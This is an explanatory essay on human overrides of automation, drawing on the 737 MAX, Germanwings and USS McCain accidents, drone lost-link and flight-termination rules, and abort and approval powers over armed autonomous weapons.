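Investigators disagreed about how much blame the crew deserved. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that a crew could have recovered by managing the event properly under existing procedures. It also reports that MCAS was largely unknown before the Lion Air crash, and that regulators afterwards had airlines give pilots written instructions without formal training. The NTSB may be right, since lower thrust would have made the aircraft easier to hold.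 But if an override works only when a startled crew completes four steps in the right order, some crews will not recover.

Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each event, and never to push the nose down further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. Auto GCAS always had similar limits. It makes one short recovery and then returns control to a pilot who knows the system is there.

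### Germanwings Flight 9525

Always giving pilots the last word, as the 737 MAX might suggest, would not protect passengers from a pilot who intends to crash. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 waited until the captain left the cockpit, then deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The official French report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), found no faults in the aircraft that could have contributed. It concluded that the co-pilot had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, which he had not reported to his employer.

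Within half a minute of the cockpit door closing, he changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting. The autopilot flew the descent and stayed on until impact ten minutes later. The descent stayed within the A320's limits, which restrict how the aircraft flies, such as its bank angle and how close it comes to a stall, but not where it goes.

The buzzer requesting entry to the cockpit sounded six and a half minutes before impact. The captain had the time and the skill to save the aircraft, but no way to reach the controls. An ordinary code on the door's keypad only sounds the buzzer. An emergency code, meant for cases where the pilots have collapsed, unlocks the door after 15 seconds if nobody inside responds. Anyone in the cockpit can override both codes by moving a switch to "LOCK", which disables the keypad for five minutes, and can repeat this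 before the time runs out.

The door worked as its designers intended. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators wanted cockpits that nobody could force their way into, and they assumed the threat would come from the cabin. BEA considered several changes, including fingerprint access for the crew and a key that a pilot would take when leaving the cockpit. It judged that each would weaken security or add cost for little gain. It did not recommend redesigning the door because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater danger.

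Europe's aviation safety agency instead advised airlines to keep two crew members in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could at least open the door, and another person's presence might deter a suicidal pilot. The BEA saw a benefit but noted that pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft even with a second pilot beside them, and that letting more people into the cockpit creates security risks.

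The aircraft's terrain system only gave a warning, 25 seconds before impact. An automatic recovery like the F-16's might have saved the aircraft, but the co-pilot would have cancelled the recovery if he could. Pilots need to be able to cancel a recovery because the software may be wrong, and the software can't distinguish a pilot correcting its mistake from one trying to crash.

Requiring two people to cancel would stop a lone pilot from misusing the switch, but it would also leave an honest pilot stuck with faulty software if the other pilot were ill or out of the cockpit. Whether to require two people depends on how often each situation occurs and on whether the recovery software is more like Auto GCAS or the original MCAS.

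No one on the ground could have intervened either. The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it, and a controller first questioned the descent nearly three minutes after it began. The controllers could only call on the radio. Letting them take control of the aircraft would have bypassed the locked door, but it would also have given hijackers a system outside the aircraft to attack.

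### The USS *John S. McCain*

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was overtaking other ships at the entrance to the Singapore Strait when it turned left across the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The crew believed they had lost steering, but the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* concluded that "steering was never physically lost".

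The ship's controls were on touchscreens, and sailors could steer from five stations. Two of these, the helm and the "lee helm", were side by side on the bridge. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and manage speed at once, and ordered the sailor at the lee helm to take over the throttles. Control of the steering also moved to the lee helm, which nobody had ordered or noticed.

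| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:36 | The captain orders the steering into backup manual mode |
| 05:19 | The captain orders the throttles moved to the lee helm |
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm, and the rudder centres |
| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering; the tanker is about 530 metres away |
| 05:22:05 | The captain orders the ship to slow to 10 knots, but the lee helmsman slows only the left propeller |
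| 05:23:01 | The aft steering room takes control, with its console set to 33 degrees of left rudder |
| 05:23:16 | The helm takes the steering back |
| 05:23:24 | The two throttles finally match |
| About 05:24 | The ships collide |

To the helmsman, the steering appeared to have failed. He had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current. When control of the steering passed to the lee helmsman, who didn't know he had it, the rudder centred, the ship drifted left, and the helmsman's wheel had no effect. Slowing down, normally a sensible precaution, made things worse, because the right propeller was turning faster and turned the ship further left. The ship's rate of turn doubled from about a quarter to half a degree per second.

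The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official report, explains how control of the McCain's steering could pass between stations unnoticed. In backup manual mode, any station can take control without permission or acknowledgement from the station in control. This mode uses analogue circuits instead of the steering computer, and the captain may have chosen it to have more direct control in heavy traffic. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision*, the mode also removed a safeguard against accidental transfers.

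The bridge had an override for this situation, which Professional Mariner describes as a large red button that would have returned the steering to the main helm. The crew had nearly three minutes to press it, but nobody did because they thought it sent the steering to the aft station. The misunderstanding may have arisen because the aft station had an override of the same name that did take control there. According to the NTSB's findings, as reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing the bridge button would probably have avoided the collision.

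The sailors were badly prepared. Some were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a different steering system. The written procedures on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control between stations, and the officer responsible for training standards lacked a general understanding of the process. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman reported no sleep the night before. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design made the errors more likely.

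### The safety pilot in the X-62A

The US Air Force is now testing aircraft that AI software flies while a pilot on board holds final authority. The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, always flies with a safety pilot on board, FlightGlobal reports. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat while AI agents flew dogfight manoeuvres against a simulated threat, and nobody touched the flight controls.

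The pilots fly the aircraft to the test area, then hand control to the AI using a tablet in the cockpit, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. They stand by to take control back. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes their role as disengaging the AI agent for safety.

Defense One (2026) reported that in a test in late 2025, the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile and took evasive action without pilot input. In the latest results, from Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), an AI agent used data from an operational sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a real aircraft over eight flights.

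Those results are impressive, but 27 intercepts is a small sample for judging reliability. Even if all of them succeeded, in independent trials under similar conditions, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in ten (a rate of 10.5% would produce 27 successes in a row 5% of the time). To judge the override, it would be more useful to know how often safety pilots had to disengage the AI, why, and how quickly they did it.

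The Air Force is also adding limits on the AI. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests in April 2026 of safety rules that keep an autonomous agent within operating limits set by its users. Unlike Airbus software, which constrains the pilot, these separate rules constrain the AI, and the pilot can disengage it.

In July 2026 the work moved to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the operational fleet, converted under the VENOM programme. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) explains that the pilot changes between human and AI control with one switch.

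A safety pilot has the same basic job as the safety driver in Uber's test car, and could lose attention in the same way. But the pilot is highly trained, knows when the AI has control, and watches it fly manoeuvres planned in advance. At a safe height, the pilot also has time to notice the aircraft heading somewhere it shouldn't. In combat, a pilot could hardly judge during a two-second evasive turn whether the AI had picked the right direction. A safety pilot therefore makes testing safer but protects much less against bad tactical decisions. That limit will matter more if pilots go on to direct teams of uncrewed aircraft while flying their own, as the developers plan.

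### What a usable override needs

The crews of the *McCain* and the Ethiopian airliner had working overrides but couldn't use them in time. The US shipping regulation *Manual alternate control systems* (eCFR) requires a ship's manual backup controls to be readily accessible and to include a way to override the automation. The *McCain*'s red button would appear to satisfy a rule like that. A better rule would also specify what the crew can see, what they have to do, and how often they practise it.

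The crew first needs a clear display of who is in control. It has to show each function separately, because the *McCain*'s steering and its two throttles could each be controlled from a different station. When control of the steering moved to another station, the helmsman needed a message on his own panel, preferably with a sound. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes the problem as confusion over "who had control of what". Pilots of the 737 MAX had even less information, because nothing in the cockpit showed that MCAS was active. They had to infer it from the movement of the trim wheel, which also turns by itself in normal flight.

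Displays should also be alike across a fleet, so that a sailor who changes ships can find the information in the same place. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the US Navy was working to do this and to bring back physical throttles. A person can see and feel where a physical lever is set, and would notice if one of a pair was further forward.

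In routine use, control should pass to another station only when the operator who has it agrees. An emergency override has to work without that agreement, since that operator may be the problem. It should take one unmistakable action that does the same thing every time. VENOM's switch comes close to this. The *McCain*'s button needed only one press, but the crew misunderstood what it did, so a label such as "STEER FROM HERE" might have worked better than "Emergency Override to Manual".

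Overriding the machine should also leave the crew with the controls they need to carry on. The 737 MAX's cutout switches stopped MCAS, but also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to reverse its effects. This is the most likely reason the Ethiopian crew turned the electric trim back on. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have let them stop it and keep the electric trim.

Crews need to practice using even a well-designed override. MarineLink describes an accident in which a merchant ship's steering control failed. The chief officer pressed the button for the normal steering mode several times without success. After about a minute, the master used the emergency override and regained control of the rudder, but it was too late to turn the ship away. Most people would press the usual button again on a machine that normally works, and only practice is likely to replace that habit.

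Crews need to practice with unexpected failures, because the hardest part is noticing the failure, and a crew that knows one is coming doesn't practice that. A navy or an airline could trigger failures without warning in simulator sessions and record how long each crew takes to regain control. If a ship in a busy strait has a minute before it is in danger, and one crew in ten takes longer than that, the operator needs to change the training or the controls before the ship returns to the strait.

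## Uncrewed aircraft and the loss of the radio link

The sailors on the *McCain* were within reach of their controls, but the pilot of an uncrewed aircraft may be on another continent, and every override, from a small change of heading to ending the flight, has to travel by radio. A ground robot that loses its link can stop and wait for it to return, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and what it does next depends on instructions it was given beforehand.

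Operators call the loss of an uncrewed aircraft's radio link a "lost link". The cause may be a hill blocking the signal, a satellite fault, an enemy jammer, or damage to the aircraft. The aircraft often can't identify the cause, although the best response differs for each.

### What the aircraft does alone

Designers have five basic responses to choose from.

| Response | When it works well | How it can go wrong |
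|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | The interruption is short | The aircraft drains its battery in a spot the signal doesn't reach |
| Return to the launch site | The aircraft is sound and the way back is clear | Headwinds, high ground or other traffic; in war, it can lead the enemy to the operator |
| Land at a set point | Home is too far away | People or vehicles have moved onto the site |
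| Continue the mission | The destination is the safest place to land | Nobody can call it off if circumstances change |
| Terminate the flight | The aircraft is about to leave a cleared area | It destroys a sound aircraft, and may hit someone if the area isn't clear |

Many aircraft use several of these in sequence. A delivery drone might hover for thirty seconds, then head home, then divert to a landing site if its battery runs low. The operator normally sets the sequence before take-off and has to update it during a long flight, because a route home that was clear in the morning may run through a thunderstorm by the afternoon.

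A drone that loses its link may not have enough battery to return home against the wind. Suppose a drone has an airspeed of 15 metres per second and a tailwind of 8 metres per second. It covers the first 12 kilometres in under nine minutes. If it then loses its link and turns back, it makes only 7 metres per second over the ground and needs almost 29 minutes to get home. With 30 minutes of battery in total, it would come down at an unplanned spot about 9 kilometres into the return trip. It needed a landing site downwind instead.

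Air traffic controllers also need to know what an uncrewed aircraft will do after it loses its radio link. In the United States, the aircraft can transmit the transponder code 7400, so controllers know that its pilot can no longer control it. The code doesn't show where the aircraft will go next, so controllers can keep other aircraft out of its path only if the operator has given them the route in advance.

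### When the aircraft doesn't follow the plan

On 13 May 2009 a US Predator drone lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground. It didn't return to base, and investigators still hadn't found a crash site four months later (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, 2009). Three weeks before the May loss, another Predator had lost contact and crashed while carrying a Hellfire missile (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report*, 2009).

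A lost radio link can be a symptom of a more serious failure. On 18 May 2015 an MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, stopped responding to its pilot over Afghanistan. It went into a sharp descending left turn and sent back a stream of warnings, and four minutes later the crew lost all contact. The *United States Air Force Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the loss to a direct or near lightning strike, which caused several systems to fail and left the aircraft uncontrollable.

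A lost-link plan would have helped little, because it needs a working autopilot and control surfaces. The same lightning strike disabled both the operator's override and the aircraft's ability to operate without it. Designers can reduce this risk with separate wiring and shielding, but they can't assume that an aircraft with a failed radio is otherwise working.

In August 2011, a controller in California lost every data link to an EQ-4B Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that the controller followed the proper procedures without success. The aircraft flew on until ordinary turbulence upset it, then fell from 51,000 feet onto uninhabited ground. The accident board couldn't identify a clear cause for the loss of the links.

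### The Reaper that headed for the border

On the morning of 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed Air Force aircraft brought it down in a remote area in the north, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The MQ-9 hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries. Harwood reported in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that the Air Force didn't know at the time how or why the operators had lost control.

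More details emerged the next year. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article drawing on a New York Times report about leaked Pentagon documents, says the controllers repeatedly tried to regain control as the Reaper flew towards Tajikistan. The Air Force then sent an F-15E from Bagram, and the fighter hit the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile. At the last minute, a controller regained control of the Reaper and steered it into the mountain.

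The fighter was an override that didn't depend on the Reaper's radio or software, but it had to be close enough to reach the Reaper in time. For example, a drone flying at 300 km/h would reach a border 100 kilometres away in 20 minutes. A fighter based 200 kilometres from the drone would need about 13 minutes to get there at 900 km/h, leaving less than seven minutes to recognise the problem, give up on the radio, get permission to shoot, and take off.

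While the radio link works, the pilot can deliberately crash the aircraft, so nobody has to shoot it down. In June 2020 an MQ-9 over Africa developed a catastrophic fuel leak and couldn't return to base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020* reports that the crew had orders to fly it into the ground as hard as possible so that nobody could recover it.

### Ending a flight on purpose

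Civil operators have no fighter jets to intercept an uncrewed aircraft, and a test range can't wait for a fighter to arrive. Both need flight termination, which means deliberately ending an aircraft's flight to protect the people below. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets out how to build flight termination systems for US test ranges. It covers rockets, missiles and uncrewed aircraft, and applies when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs such a system.

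An aeroplane can keep gliding after its engine is cut. One that glides 20 metres forward for every metre it descends could travel 200 kilometres from a height of 10 kilometres. RCC 319 therefore requires that flight termination leave an aircraft unstable and unable to glide, so that it falls within an area the range has already evacuated. Moving the control surfaces to make the aircraft tumble may be preferable to using explosives, and the operator can add a parachute to save the airframe. A solid-fuel rocket motor is harder to switch off, so the termination system usually has to break it open.

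The termination command goes to a receiver with its own power supply, independent of the aircraft's other systems. The receiver must accept an "arm" command before it will act on a "terminate" command, and termination is irrevocable. For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the ordinary control link provides a second way to end the flight, but it can't block the independent termination system. Unless the range waives this requirement, range safety staff operate the console, so that the decision doesn't rest with the team flying the aircraft, who may have spent years building it and would be tempted to delay termination.

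For most ranges, a delay of up to a quarter of a second between command and action is acceptable. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 50 metres in that time. The human operator usually takes far longer to decide than the equipment takes to respond.

All this is meant to keep the risk to the public below a set limit. RCC 319 refers to a companion standard, RCC 321, for the acceptable level of risk. The usual US limits are one expected casualty per 10,000 missions across the whole public and a one-in-a-million chance of any individual becoming a casualty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also applies these limits to licensed rocket launches.

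Suppose an experimental aircraft goes out of control once in 1,000 flights and always reaches a nearby town. If the wreckage covers 200 square metres and the town has 1,000 people per square kilometre, each crash injures 0.2 people on average. That is 2 casualties per 10,000 flights, twice the limit. A termination system that fails once in 1,000 uses would reduce this to 2 casualties per 10 million flights.

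RCC 319 requires a reliability of 0.999 with 95% statistical confidence. Demonstrating this directly would take almost 3,000 consecutive successful trials. A test range instead treats the requirement as met if the system complies with the standard's design rules and passes its component and pre-flight tests. The 0.999 figure is therefore closer to a design target than a measured success rate.

A civil accident in England showed what can happen when an uncrewed aircraft has no working independent channel. In July 2019 a 95-kilogram demonstrator for a racing aircraft stopped responding to its pilot at Goodwood, and the operator's kill switch had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace that airliners use on their way to Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses.

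The termination link can also fail, so RCC 319 allows an aircraft to terminate its own flight after a set time without a signal. If the aircraft has an autopilot, designers can require that both the control link and the termination link be lost first. A newer type of system needs no link. It compares the vehicle's position with limits loaded before the flight and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. This avoids the delay of waiting for a human decision, but it leaves out the person who might notice that the position data is wrong.

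### A signal meant for another aircraft

A termination system can itself cause a crash. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* reports that on 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk flying at 41,000 feet over the China Lake range in California picked up a test signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data, and set its flaps for a spiral into the desert. The termination system worked as designed, and the Air Force lost a $45 million aircraft.

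The aviation reporter Norris explains that the system relied on three radio tones. If the aircraft lost the first, a constant monitoring tone, it would fly home. The second armed the termination system, and the third kept it from activating. The aircraft was banking when the signal from Nellis arrived, and the turn briefly cut off the third tone.

The aircraft's height made the problem worse. The transmitter was more than 250 kilometres away, but an aircraft at 41,000 feet can receive signals from the ground up to about 460 kilometres away. At 120 metres, a typical height for a small drone, that distance falls to about 45 kilometres. The two ranges belonged to separate areas, and FlightGlobal reported that they didn't have to coordinate their frequencies day to day.

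The aircraft couldn't distinguish its own team's command from another team's. Encrypting the command solved this, because the receiver then accepts only messages made with the right key. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) lists the 1999 crash among the events that prompted the encrypted system. The system first flew with production equipment in July 2010, more than eleven years after the crash, and by March 2011 it had completed about 80 ground and flight operations without a failure. RCC 319 now also requires the termination signal to be about 16 times stronger than the receiver needs across 95% of directions around the vehicle, which should make a banking turn less dangerous.

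### What civil rules require

Most commercial drone pilots in the United States must keep the aircraft in sight or obtain an individual waiver, CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. By law, the final rule is due by 7 December 2026. It went to the White House for review on 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a Transportation Department official predicted in July that the final text would closely match what was already public.

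The proposal summarized in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* would require operators to have adequate radio coverage and procedures for lost communications. They could fly over people, but not over concerts, sporting events or crowded parks, which would limit the harm if a drone comes down. They would also have to report losses of control or communication, which would give the FAA the data to judge how often lost-link plans work.

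For larger operations, a "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, without needing a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025) published a counterproposal for a separate category of low-risk flights, in which a certificated pilot is responsible for each flight and flies by hand or along a simple programmed route. The objection to coordinators without a certificate is strongest where intervening means steering the aircraft. A coordinator who can only order a drone to return or land needs to know when to do so and where it will come down, but doesn't need to be able to fly it.

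*The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that a coordinator could not be assigned more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case. Both provisions are sensible, but a phone network failure like the one in San Francisco could cut off twenty drones at once, and all of them might head for the same landing site. To prevent this, an operator would have to give them different heights, routes and landing sites before take-off.

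A drone that loses its link would also have to avoid other aircraft by itself. Under the proposal, drones would yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some airspace, aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones. A private pilot who isn't broadcasting there would have to spot and avoid a small drone that its operator can no longer steer.

The European Union's product rules for drones, Delegated Regulation 2019/945 and its 2020 amendment, require drones in several classes to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or else end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on others. Two classes meant for higher-risk flights, C5 and C6, must also give the pilot a way to terminate the flight. This mechanism must be independent of the automatic flight control, force the drone down, and prevent it from moving horizontally under power. In class C6,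 which covers certain flights beyond the pilot's sight, it must also be independent of the system that keeps the drone inside its programmed boundaries.

A forced descent makes sense for these classes because their standard flights take place over ground the operator controls. A drone that loses power at 120 metres while moving at 20 metres per second falls for about five seconds and lands up to 100 metres further on, so the operator has to keep people out of a margin at least that wide. A delivery drone over a city has no such margin, so it needs a parachute or enough independent control to reach a rooftop or park. For that drone, a rule requiring immediate descent could increase the danger.

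### Jamming and the pressure to do without a link

A civil regulator can keep drones out of places with poor radio coverage. An army can't, because its enemy decides where to jam.

In Ukraine, both sides use small attack drones that an operator flies by watching live video. The radio link tends to be weakest near the target, because defenders place jammers there and the drone drops low enough for buildings and hills to block the signal. The operator therefore loses the picture when it would best show whether the vehicle ahead is a troop carrier or an ambulance.

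One response to the loss of the radio link is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone for the last part of the flight towards a target the operator has selected. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 of these guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, a large order but a small fraction of the millions of drones Ukraine uses each year. After Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, its security service reported longer autonomous flights, in which drones that had lost their signal continued along a planned route using AI.

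A drone that locks on to a target from a kilometre away and flies at 25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to arrive. In that time a car can drive 600 metres and a pedestrian can walk about 50. If the radio link is lost, the operator can't abort the attack when a bus pulls up beside the target. People most want an override in the chaos and jamming of a battlefield, but those conditions also cut the link it depends on.

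Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy if they trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the commands, so radio jamming has no effect on it, and the operator can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. Russian forces began using these drones in significant numbers in 2024, and both sides were flying them widely in 2025. The spool adds weight and limits the range, often to between 10 and 20 kilometres. The cable can also snag or break, so a designer still has to decide what the drone does if that happens.

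Fibre-optic cable weakens the claim that jamming forces armies to give up human control, at least for short-range attacks. It is no use for a drone flying hundreds of kilometres or for a fast jet. Whatever the rules on the use of force permit, a commander who wants control over these aircraft when the link is lost has to set limits in advance. The commander might allow a drone to attack only inside a marked area and only for the next ten minutes, and otherwise have it turn back or crash somewhere empty. These limits still work under jamming, but they don't cover events nobody expected, such as a bus entering the area.

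### Directing uncrewed wingmen

Some air forces plan to shorten the radio link by putting the person in charge in a fighter that flies with a group of uncrewed aircraft. Prototypes of two such aircraft for the US Air Force first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. Also in October, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone during a test over Nevada.

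These uncrewed wingmen fly themselves, and a fighter pilot assigns them tasks, such as searching an area or holding at a point. The pilot is already flying one aircraft and can hardly take over steering another, so the practical overrides are to abort a task, send the wingman somewhere safe, or order it home.

How many wingmen one pilot can direct depends on how long each can go without attention. Robotics researchers call the number a person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it as

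fan-out = (time it can be left alone + time each instruction takes) ÷ time each instruction takes

A pilot who does nothing else can direct five uncrewed wingmen if each can go 60 seconds between instructions and each instruction takes 15 seconds. If flying the fighter takes half the pilot's attention, the number falls to two, which happens to match the US Air Force's 2023 planning assumption of two wingmen per fighter. Better autonomy raises the number by letting each aircraft go longer without instructions, but the pilot then knows less about what each one is doing.

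The formula also describes average conditions, but overrides matter most in emergencies. If four wingmen misidentify the same decoy, the pilot will take 45 seconds to deal with the first three before instructing the last. A single command that makes all four break off would be much faster and is simple enough to practise. The safest number of wingmen is therefore the number a pilot can call off together in an emergency, which may differ from the number the pilot can usefully direct.

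A short link between aircraft flying together is harder to jam than one to a distant satellite, but the uncrewed wingmen still need a plan for losing it. If they returned to the crewed fighter, several aircraft with no working link could end up close to a pilot who is manoeuvring hard. It would be safer for them to fly to a set meeting point, with a different height for each aircraft.

### The override channel as a target

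Attackers have reason to target any channel that lets an operator divert or destroy an aircraft. They can imitate the operator's commands, or send false satellite navigation signals so that the aircraft flies to the wrong place while still following its instructions. In 2012, University of Texas researchers used false GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. An attacker who breaks into the operator's computers doesn't need to imitate commands and may gain control of the whole fleet.

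A supplier may also be able to disable aircraft it has already sold, by its own choice or on its government's orders. In March 2025, after European buyers worried that Washington could switch off their F-35s, the programme's office denied that the fighter had a kill switch. Even without one, a supplier can ground a fleet within months by withholding software updates and spare parts. It could ground uncrewed aircraft within minutes if they rely on its servers for every flight.

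The main defence against forged commands is authentication. The sender adds to each message a code that only someone with the secret key could produce, and the aircraft rejects any message with the wrong code. The message also needs a counter or time stamp, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "return home" command and replay it the next day. The proposed Part 108 would require operators to protect their networks from unauthorised access, and manufacturers to protect aircraft from deliberate electronic interference.

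Authentication can cause a legitimate override to fail, because a crew that loads the wrong key before take-off can't control the aircraft. Authentication also can't stop jamming, which could bring down any aircraft that ends its flight when it loses the signal, much as it could halt a ground robot. Bringing down an aircraft this way is tolerable over a closed, evacuated range, but not over a city or a battlefield.

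Another defence is for the vehicle to accept only remote commands that make it safer. Suppose the remote channel can only send a delivery drone home or to an approved landing site. An attacker who took over the channel could cancel deliveries, but couldn't aim the drone at anyone, because the channel can't set a new destination or switch off collision avoidance. This limit would also make it reasonable to give the police access to the channel.

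Cutting the motors to terminate a flight protects people if the aircraft is over an empty field but endangers them if it is over a school. A designer could have the aircraft refuse to terminate over populated areas, but it would then need to know where it is, and a faulty navigation system may be the reason for the command. It makes more sense to give many people access to a return or land command, while termination would need its own receiver, its own key and perhaps approval from two people.

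Military aircraft can't rely on harmless commands in the same way, because an enemy who could send every attacking drone home would stop the attack without firing. Even a command to turn back therefore needs strong authentication. Authentication may not keep out a supplier, who may hold valid keys. A buyer can insist on holding the only keys, running the control software on its own servers, and testing that the aircraft still flies and obeys its own operators when disconnected from the supplier.

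## Stopping an armed system before or during an attack

An armed vehicle can attack the wrong target even when its autopilot, brakes and radio all work properly. "Human control" of a weapon can mean any of three powers that might prevent this, and a weapon may allow one without the others.

### Approval, abort and shutdown

Approval is a person's permission to attack, and the weapon doesn't strike without it. An abort calls off an attack already under way. Shutdown turns off the vehicle or its weapon, so it can't attack until someone turns it on again. Strictly speaking, approval isn't an override, because it starts an attack instead of cancelling one.

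Requiring approval and allowing an abort differ most when the operator does nothing. If the operator is overloaded, asleep or cut off by jamming, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while one that only allows an abort goes ahead with the attack.

Suppose an army plans 100 attacks, and the software has picked the wrong target in ten of them. The radio link works 70% of the time. When it works, the operator recognises 80% of wrong targets and never rejects a right one.

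| Operator's power | Wrong targets attacked | Right targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1.4 | 63 |
| Abort only | 4.4 | 90 |

With these invented figures, relying on an abort triples the number of wrong attacks, but the army also hits 27 more of its intended targets. The comparison probably makes the abort look better than it is, because an operator who has to intervene during an attack has less time to look and may catch fewer mistakes.

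Shutdown disables the whole weapon rather than stopping a single attack. It suits a weapon that keeps choosing bad targets, since aborting each attack separately would be slow and operators would eventually miss one. But shutting down a weapon that protects people leaves them exposed.

### Waving off a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy searches for radar signals and attacks their source without an operator's approval. The company's later Harop has a camera and a radio link, so an operator can watch the target during the dive and abort the attack, which sends the munition back to circling.

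Shortly before impact, it becomes too late for an operator to wave off a munition. Suppose a small munition dives at 45 metres per second. The video and the command each take 0.2 seconds to arrive, a practised operator needs one second to see a problem and press the button, and the munition needs about 1.5 seconds to pull out of the dive. The operator's last chance comes 2.9 seconds before impact, when the munition is about 130 metres away. In that time, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers about 15 metres, which could be enough to bring them into the blast area.

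An operator can't make up for a careless approval by watching the weapon dive. Before the attack, the operator may have time to compare the target with other intelligence or ask a colleague. During the dive, the operator can realistically check only for visible changes, such as a bus pulling up.

The munition also needs a safe way to end its flight after a wave-off. It still carries a live warhead, its battery is draining, and many models can't land. Cutting the motor would drop explosives on whatever is below. A better design lets the operator disarm the fuse and crash the munition in an empty place, although a disarmed warhead can still endanger whoever finds it.

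A designer could require the operator to keep confirming the attack by holding down a switch throughout the dive, and have the munition turn away if the signal stopped. This protects bystanders when the link fails, but it lets the enemy protect any target with a jammer. An army that expects heavy jamming will be tempted to let the attack continue after the signal is lost, which moves the risk from its own soldiers to the people near the target.

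### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require an override in every weapon. Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate", and a commander could exercise that judgment entirely before launch by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

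The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | Must the operator be able to abort? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, by definition |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Not specifically |

A homing missile is semi-autonomous if an operator selected its target, even if nobody can recall it. The same applies to the attack drones with terminal guidance used in Ukraine.

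An operator-supervised weapon must let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This wording allows for some damage first, but the directive doesn't specify how much, or how long the operator should have to intervene. The operator must be able to intervene even when the weapon system has failed. A stop command that runs through the same software as the targeting would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

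All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. If its link to the operator is down, it can only end the engagement. This rule works well for a munition that has drifted off course or taken too long, but it is weaker against mistaken identity, because a weapon that misidentifies an ambulance as a troop carrier may detect no breach of its limits.

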